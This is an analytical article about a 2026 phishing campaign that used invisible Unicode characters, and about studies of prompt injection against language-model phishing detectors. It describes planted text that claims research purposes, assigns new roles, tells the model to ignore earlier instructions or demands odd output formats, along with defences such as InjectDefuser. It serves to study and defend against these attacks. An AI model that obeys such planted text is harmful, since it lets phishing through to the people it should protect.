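Normalisation doesn't always delete invisible characters. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) describes a classifier whose normalisation step lowercases text and removes extra spaces. Neither change would remove the invisible character from "funding", although the classifier's tokeniser might.

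Kochavi and Wolstencroft don't compare a model's verdicts on the same emails with and without the invisible character, so we don't know how much it helped. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) provides some evidence from text messages. It used invisible characters to mislead spam detectors and confirmed that the characters survived delivery to real Android phones and iPhones. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more reassuring result. Its models made 42 correct predictions out of 45 on emails with odd characters. However, this is weak evidence about deliberate attacks, because there were only five such emails and the characters came from old mail software.

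Splitting words is an old trick. Of the 386 phishing emails in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, 16 split words with formatting code. The 2026 campaign stood out for its choice of character and the number of emails.

### More than a million emails a day

Microsoft tracked the campaign with a signature, in this case a rule that detects tag characters. The signature matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday 8 February and more than 1.3 million the next day. Weekday volumes then ranged from 1 million to 2.37 million during the first, most intense phase, peaking on 26 February. They had fallen by about 80 percent by late March and dropped sharply after 15 May. The campaign almost stopped at weekends, which suggests that the attackers used scheduled bulk mailings.

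On 9 February the emails came from 148 domains with names made of words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". The busiest domain accounted for 30,442 matches, so blocking it would have stopped only about 2 percent of that day's total. The attackers also kept replacing their domains.

They sent the emails through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing platform. The padded phishing emails imitated newsletters only in their text, but these were also delivered like newsletters, from servers with an established reputation. ActiveCampaign replaced their links with links to its own tracking domains, as it does for every customer. A filter that checked the first address in a link would therefore find a domain used by many honest businesses.

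The campaign was hard to block by internet address. During two weeks that Microsoft examined, about 92 percent of the campaign's daily volume came from one small range of addresses, but ActiveCampaign also used that range for ordinary newsletters, so blocking it would have stopped other customers' mail too.

Before publishing, Microsoft shared its findings with ActiveCampaign. The platform tested the technique on its content-moderation systems and said altered messages received "the same moderation verdicts as their unobfuscated equivalents". It also said it treats heavy use of invisible characters as suspicious and is expanding its use of AI to detect abusive customers earlier.

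The statement suggests that splitting words didn't fool ActiveCampaign's moderation, but it doesn't explain how the platform came to send more than a million of these emails a day. The moderation system could reach the same verdict with and without the invisible characters and still be wrong, for example by approving the loan offers in both cases.

### What several layers can do

An attacker who defeats one layer gains less if others remain. Suppose a filter has three layers, each of which misses 20 percent of phishing emails, and the filter stops an email if any layer detects it. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss

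0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 percent of the emails. The next table shows what happens when an attacker weakens one or two of them. All the numbers are invented.

| What the attacker does | Text analysis misses | Sender and link checks miss | Check of the linked page misses | Emails that pass, per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends ordinary phishing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 8,000 |
| Splits words | 100% | 20% | 20% | 40,000 |
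| Splits words and uses a marketing platform | 100% | 60% | 20% | 120,000 |

Even if splitting words completely defeats the text analysis, the other two layers still stop 96 percent of the emails. If text analysis were the only layer, all one million emails would get through. But the layers protect less when an attacker weakens several at once, as the loan scammers tried to do by combining invisible characters with a reputable sender. Cloaking could weaken the third layer too.

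According to Microsoft, layers that didn't depend on detecting the tag characters flagged over 99 percent of the messages. These layers included reputation and authentication checks and machine-learning classifiers. The result supports layered defence, though it comes from the company that sells the filter.

If this figure held on the peak day, those layers may have missed up to 1 percent of the 2.37 million messages, or 23,700. At 99.9 percent, which is also "over 99 percent", they would have missed 2,370.

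Neither number is a count of deliveries. Some of the remaining messages may have been stopped because of their tag characters, which would make the true number lower. But a flag doesn't always keep an email from its recipient, and Microsoft doesn't say how many flagged messages went to the junk folder or were flagged only after delivery. The 99 percent may also be an average over a longer period, and reputation checks might have done worse on a day when the attackers introduced many new domains.

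Attackers can benefit even if only a small share of the emails in such a large campaign gets through. If 23,700 emails reached inboxes and only one recipient in a thousand responded, the attackers would get about 24 victims in a day. Microsoft doesn't give the number of victims, so we can't tell how many of these emails, if any, achieved full evasion.

### When the disguise gives the email away

The tag characters helped Microsoft find the campaign. Microsoft's first signature flagged every email that contained a tag character, including harmless messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which Unicode builds from tag characters. After Microsoft excluded those flags, most of the remaining matches were still harmless and came from mail security systems or from researchers testing the technique. Then the loan scams arrived and made up about 96 percent of all the messages the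 signature flagged.

Microsoft describes the characters as a signal with few false positives. False positives are rare as a share of all email, because ordinary messages almost never contain the characters. But the chance that a matching message was phishing rose overnight. If a filter had quarantined every match on 8 February, most of those 21,000 messages would probably have been harmless. If the same number of harmless messages matched the next day, they would have made up less than 2 percent of the quarantined mail. For a precise rule, Microsoft therefore recommends looking for tag characters together with finance-themed sender names.

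A filter should also record that an invisible character was present before normalising the text. Normalisation repairs "funding" by deleting the character, but this also deletes a warning sign. The filter can work on a copy, so that the recipient still sees the Welsh flag emoji.

### A campaign that outlived its trick

The campaign began before the attackers started using invisible characters. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) traces it to emails that Fortra, another security company, had described in September 2025. Those emails also came through ActiveCampaign and targeted people applying for loans from the US Small Business Administration. Fortra found that the attackers were collecting detailed business and financial information, probably to write more convincing phishing emails later. The worst harm might therefore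 come from a later email that has no invisible characters and isn't sent through ActiveCampaign.

The campaign also continued after the attackers largely stopped splitting words in May. Microsoft doesn't explain why they stopped. The trick may not have helped enough, or the attackers may have realised that it made their emails easier to find. A defender who watched only the tag-character signature might have concluded that the campaign was over. The earlier decline is also ambiguous because the signature counted only emails with tag characters, so the attackers could have been sending fewer emails or altering fewer of them.

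Attackers can easily add or remove an invisible character, so defenders also need to track features that are harder to change. Microsoft suggests searching for the finance-themed domain names together with the format of the technical sender address, which matched about 98.5 percent of the campaign's messages. This search could stop working if the attackers moved to another platform. The email security company IRONSCALES describes a similar lure that used the Small Business Administration's name but came through Constant Contact, a different marketing service, so a rule based on ActiveCampaign's address format would miss it.

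## A test of several outcomes on phishing-site detectors

We can't tell from Microsoft's figures how much the invisible character helped the loan scammers. Researchers who build their own phishing pages can measure this kind of effect, because they know what text they added and what the correct answer is. Koide, Nakano and Chiba did this in *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) for detectors that use a language model to judge web pages.

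The study sorts attacks by their effect on the detector. In benign misclassification, the detector labels a phishing page harmless. In disruption, it gives no usable verdict, for example because the model refuses to answer. In resource consumption, the planted text creates so much extra work that the verdict becomes slow or expensive, or never arrives. These effects roughly match a wrong label, no verdict and a late verdict. The study can't show full evasion because the pages never had to get past a complete defence to reach a victim.

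### 2,000 fake login pages

Koide and colleagues built a login page for each of the ten brands that phishers imitated most in the second quarter of 2025, including Amazon, Microsoft and WhatsApp. They wrote 25 messages addressed to the model and chose eight places on a page to put them. They made a separate page for each combination of brand, message and place, for a total of 2,000 pages.

| Technique | Messages | Example | Intended effect |
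|---|---|---|---|
| False explanation | 5 | The page belongs to a university research project | "Not phishing" label |
| New role | 8 | The model is an optimistic person | "Not phishing" label |
| Forbidden subject | 4 | A request about nuclear weapons | Refusal |
| New output format | 5 | An answer in Esperanto | Unreadable verdict |
| Extra work | 3 | A full copy of the page's code | Delay, cost or a lost verdict |

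A victim would have had trouble noticing any of this text. Some of it was in code comments, or in the page title after enough spaces to push it out of the browser tab. Some was visible in principle, but in tiny letters or in almost the same colour as the background.

The models received each page's code, a screenshot and its web address. The researchers made the attack harder by choosing famous brands and giving every page a random string of letters as its domain, which is a strong sign of phishing. Without the planted text, every model recognised all ten pages as phishing in all five attempts.

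Identical templates make results easier to compare, but real phishing pages are less uniform, so Koide and colleagues also altered real ones. These pages imitated 25 brands, from Netflix to the US Postal Service, and 225 altered pages were tested in each condition. With 225 pages, a success rate near 40 percent has a margin of error of at least 6 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 2,000 pages.

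The researchers tested four models with three sets of instructions. The minimal prompt was only a question about whether the page was phishing. The detailed prompt included instructions to check the page's domain, appearance and code, and descriptions of common tricks. The third set added the researchers' own defence, InjectDefuser.

### What the success rate counts

Koide and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the detector fails to return a valid "phishing" verdict. If *N* is the number of altered pages, *W* the number that the detector labels "not phishing", and *M* the number for which it gives no readable verdict, then

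attack success rate = (*W* + *M*) / *N*

A refusal, an error from a safety filter and an answer in the wrong format therefore count as much as a "not phishing" label. Counting them equally makes sense if the system fails open. If it fails closed, only the *W* pages get through. In the following invented example, three detectors each examine 100 altered pages.

| Detector | "Not phishing" | No verdict | Attack success rate | Pages that pass if it fails open | Pages that pass if it fails closed |
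|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 40% | 40 | 40 |
| B | 15 | 25 | 40% | 40 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 40 | 40% | 40 | 0 |

Detector C's operator could stop every attack by changing one rule, while detector A's operator needs a better model or better instructions. If a fourth detector labelled all 100 pages correctly but took ten minutes over each, the attack success rate would be zero, even if victims had typed in their passwords before the labels arrived.

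### Results by model and technique

The success rates on the 2,000 pages varied widely.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Detailed prompt | With InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 10.1% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 76.2% | 26.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 75.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 36.7% |

The detailed prompt helped GPT-5 a great deal but made Grok 4 Fast easier to fool. Koide and colleagues suspect that the longer instructions left Grok less able to tell which text belonged to its task. An operator who improves a prompt for one model can't assume that it will protect another.

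False explanations worked best. With the minimal prompt, they succeeded on 58.3 percent of pages against GPT-5 and 97.3 percent against Grok 4 Fast. The models' output often repeated the planted claim as the reason for the verdict, even though the page imitated a well-known brand at a meaningless address. Giving the model a new role succeeded on 35.6 percent of pages against GPT-5 and 85.2 percent against Llama 4.

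The success rate of text about forbidden subjects depended most on the model, much as it did in malware scanning. Such text succeeded on 15.9 percent of pages with GPT-5 and 84.4 percent with Llama 4.

GPT-5's overall rate of 39.9 percent equals 797 pages. By these percentages, 461 of those pages came from the 13 messages meant to get a "not phishing" label. The other 336, or 42 percent, came from messages meant to cause a refusal, an unreadable answer or extra work. These counts group pages by the intended result, which may differ from what the model returned.

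One of the formatting messages was an instruction to answer as a police dog. The model put a bark where the software expected "true" or "false", but in its explanation it correctly identified the page as phishing because it copied Microsoft's login and wasn't on Microsoft's domain. The attack still counted as a success because the software couldn't read the verdict.

Text in the code generally worked better than text that appeared on the page. With the minimal prompt, text in scripts and comments succeeded on 98.6 percent of pages with Llama 4, compared with 63.2 percent for faint text on the visible page. With GPT-5, the faint text succeeded only 5.2 percent of the time. Removing hidden text before calling the model might therefore prevent many of these failures, though the researchers didn't test this. They also warn that text inside images may become more effective as models get better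 at reading images.

### Instructions in the web address

In a separate test, Koide and colleagues put the text in the pages' web addresses and left the pages unchanged. They tested 200 cases, combining five short messages, four parts of the address and ten brands. With the minimal prompt, the success rate was 20 percent for GPT-5 and 22 percent for Llama 4.

All 40 of GPT-5's failures came from one message, which told the model to ignore earlier instructions and made it refuse to answer every time. Llama 4 rarely refused. Most of its failures came from labelling pages harmless because their addresses mentioned research, training or development. A system that failed closed would have stopped all the attacks on GPT-5 but few of those on Llama 4.

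Gemma 3 resisted every message in this test, although it had done badly when the text was in the page. Grok 4 Fast did worse with InjectDefuser than with the detailed prompt alone, at 8 percent compared with 2 percent.

### Detectors that work in steps

Some detectors use the language model only for narrower tasks, such as identifying the brand on a page or checking whether the domain belongs to that brand. Koide and colleagues recreated two such steps from published detectors and tested each on 40 altered pages. Attacks on brand identification succeeded on between 2.5 and 12.5 percent of pages. GPT-5 did worst, and the researchers think more capable models may be more sensitive to small details, including planted ones.

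A mistake in one step can determine a detector's verdict. In *MemoPhishAgent*, Chen, Kafai and colleagues (2026) tested this with phishing pages hosted on large platforms. They added text to each screenshot claiming that the page was the official site of the platform's owner. If the first step identified the owner as the page's brand, the second step found that the brand matched the domain, and the detector passed the page.

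The share of phishing pages that this two-step detector caught fell from 80 to 52 percent. For Chen and colleagues' own detector, which also examines the page's text and links and compares the page with earlier cases, the share fell only from 90 to 88 percent. Chen and colleagues designed the attack to target the two-step detector, so the comparison favours their own. Their detector's overall accuracy fell further, from 96 to 86 percent, so the small drop in detection understates the damage.

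### The three parts of InjectDefuser

InjectDefuser's first part strengthens the prompt. It puts the page's content between markers with a random identifier, so an attacker can't forge the end of the content, and tells the model not to trust or obey anything between them. It also tells the model to reject excuses such as "research purposes" and splits the web address into its parts. These changes mainly prevent wrong labels, but the prompt also tells the model to ignore requests for a different format.

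The second part gives the main model independent evidence about the brand. A small language model identifies the brand from the page's title and description, and the software looks up that brand's genuine domains and adds them to the prompt. The main model can then compare the page's domain with the genuine ones, regardless of what is written on the page. This should prevent wrong labels in both directions, because it helps the model recognise genuine sites as well as fake ones.

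Output validation, the third part, deals with missing verdicts. The software checks that the answer has the right format, contains the required fields and uses permitted values. It repairs small mistakes and flags serious ones as possible attacks. It can't detect a correctly formatted but false "not phishing" verdict.

All five of GPT-5's remaining failures with InjectDefuser were answers in a broken format. They count towards the 0.3 percent, but a system that held back every page that got a broken answer would have stopped them too. Koide and colleagues are cautious about this rule because a technical fault would make the system treat harmless pages as malicious.

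No part of the defence limits how long the model can work. The stronger prompt may stop the model from following a request for extra work, but if it doesn't, output validation can only check the answer after the model finishes.

Koide and colleagues tested the defence only as a whole, so we can't tell how much each part contributes. The list of genuine domains covered the brands in the experiment, but a real list would have gaps, and an attacker could imitate a brand that isn't on it. The small model that identifies the brand reads text the attacker controls, so an attacker could also target that model.

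The models didn't always mention the attack in their explanations. With InjectDefuser, GPT-5 explicitly recognised planted instructions on 871 pages and Llama 4 on only three. An operator who wanted to treat planted text as a warning sign would therefore need a separate check for it.

### False alarms and running time

InjectDefuser's largest drawback was false positives on one model. With the defence, Gemma 3 wrongly flagged 25.2 percent of legitimate pages, a rate no browser blocklist could tolerate, and still missed more than a third of the altered phishing pages. Koide and colleagues had expected that strong warnings could make a model mistake ordinary text for an attack, and they included the domain list partly to prevent this.

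The defence costs little. For GPT-5, it added at least 573 tokens to each request, which cost about $0.00072, or $720 per million pages.

With GPT-5, the whole system took an average of 14.65 seconds per website. InjectDefuser's own steps, such as naming the brand and searching for its domains, took 3.08 of those seconds, not counting any extra time the model needs for the longer prompt. Three extra seconds make little difference when a blocklist takes an hour to add a page, but someone who has clicked a link and is waiting for the page would notice them.

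These figures don't show how much an attacker can delay the detector, because Koide and colleagues give no running times under attack. Three of their messages were meant to create extra work, but they recorded only whether these messages prevented a valid "phishing" verdict. Evidence about added reasoning time has to come from the slowdown experiments on other tasks.

### Why a test on emails found lower rates

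In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Hasan and colleagues found much lower success rates. They took 1,000 phishing emails and added the same instruction to each, telling the model to classify every email as safe. This worked on 1.3 percent of the emails with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.2 percent with GPT-4o and 12.3 percent with Grok-3. They then tried six instructions on rewritten versions of 189 of these emails, for a total of 1,134 cases, and the success rates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 percent.

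The two experiments differ in nearly every respect, so their results are not good evidence that email filters resist prompt injection better than web page detectors.

| | Test on web pages | Test on emails |
|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Code, screenshot and address | Text of the email |
| Planted text | 25 messages with several aims | Six messages, all aimed at a "safe" label |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | Count as successes | Left out |
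| Items | Ten templates that every model caught before the attack | 1,000 phishing emails, or 189 rewritten ones |
| Models | GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4, Gemma 3 | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 |

An attack's measured success rate can depend entirely on how missing verdicts are counted. GPT-5 refused to answer in 40 of the 200 tests with altered web addresses and correctly answered "phishing" in the other 160. Koide and colleagues counted the refusals as successful attacks and reported a success rate of 20 percent. If they had left out unreadable answers, as Hasan and colleagues did, the rate would have been 0 out of 160.

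This doesn't explain the whole gap. The web page messages that aimed for a "not phishing" label still succeeded on 44 percent of pages with GPT-5 and the minimal prompt, although some of those successes may have been missing verdicts too. The detector's prompt probably matters more. With the detailed prompt, GPT-5's overall rate was 10.1 percent, within the range for the single instruction on emails. The other three models stayed above 55 percent, so the choice of model must also account for much of the difference.

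The planted text also differed in style. Koide and colleagues' most successful messages gave the model a believable reason to classify the page as harmless. Hasan and colleagues mostly used blunt statements in brackets, each naming the label the attacker wanted. A model may detect such text more easily, just as a person would.

The choice of emails probably pushed some of the rates up. Hasan and colleagues didn't limit the 1,000 emails to those that the models caught before the attack, so the 12.3 percent for Grok-3 may include phishing emails that it would have missed without the attack. The 189 emails came from a set that all three models had caught, and Grok-3 missed 18 of the 1,134 cases built from them. The instruction from the first test appeared in 189 of those cases, so Grok-3 missed at most 9.5 percent of the cases with that instruction, even if all 18 misses involved it.

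A test without planted text helps separate ordinary mistakes from the effect of an attack. In the CV-screening task of *LongPIBench* (2026), for example, GPT-4o gave the result the attacker wanted 5 percent of the time with no attack.

Hasan and colleagues did measure one such baseline. Before adding the six instructions, they had GPT-4o rewrite the 189 emails in more professional language. With the rewriting alone, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 12.7 percent of the emails and GPT-4o missed 4.2 percent. Surprisingly, adding the instructions lowered these rates to 2.9 and 1.1 percent. The instructions seem to have helped these models recognise the emails, which fits Sublime's experience that hidden text can reveal an attack. Only Grok-3 did worse with the instructions, missing 1.6 percent instead of none.

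Hasan and colleagues summarise their attacks' success rates as 10 to 40 percent, but the highest rate they report for missed phishing emails is 12.7 percent. The larger numbers presumably refer to the false positive rate on translated emails, which reached 44.7 percent.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many comparisons of attack success rates across AI systems use measurements that aren't comparable. The results of the two phishing studies aren't comparable either. To find out whether email or web pages are easier to attack, researchers would have to give the same models equivalent planted text in both and score the answers the same way.

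### Tests on models from 2026

Newer models have superseded all seven models in these two studies. Li and colleagues tested several of the newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra, on 100 phishing emails in October 2026. They calculated each success rate only from the emails the model had caught without an attack. They also sent the unaltered emails again to see how often a model gave a different answer, which happened in 1.5 to 5.2 percent of cases for the language models.

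The most effective forgery added false results from earlier safety checks to the email. It got 33 percent of the caught emails past GPT-6 Astra and 28 percent past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8 to 11 percent past three GLM models. These rates are higher than random variation in the models' verdicts would explain, though each model was tested on fewer than 100 emails.

Leaving out emails that a model misses anyway isolates the effect of the attack, but it also makes the filter look better than it is. GPT-6 Astra caught only 64 of the 100 phishing emails without the forgery. The forgery got about 21 of those through, so together with the 36 already missed, roughly 57 of the 100 would have passed the filter.

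False explanations still work on some models. Li and colleagues added a sentence to each email describing it as a training example, much like the claims that had worked best on web pages. Between 0 and 28 percent of the previously caught emails then got past the language models, and 62 percent got past Llama Guard 3, an older model that Meta built to classify harmful content.

An attacker who can test emails against the model also has an advantage. With up to eight attempts per email, a simple search for helpful phrases got 13 to 20 of 50 emails past GPT-6 Astra.

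Newer models may also miss phishing emails that contain no instructions for them. In *AgentPhishing*, Tan, Li and Zhao (2026) tested six models as email assistants, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six safely handled every phishing email from old public collections. Tan and colleagues then had another model write phishing emails without prompt injection and refine its approach based on how each assistant responded. Four of the six became much easier to fool, while the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash hardly changed.

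The most successful emails tended to present the request as part of work already under way, such as a colleague asking for a missing detail before a deadline they had discussed. In one small test, GPT-5.4 handled only a quarter of these emails safely, but it caught all of them when the wording relied on authority and urgency.

Tan and colleagues also counted an email as detected if the assistant archived it, ignored it or unsubscribed. An assistant that mistook a phishing email for a dull newsletter would therefore have passed their test, but Li and colleagues would have counted the same mistake as a miss.
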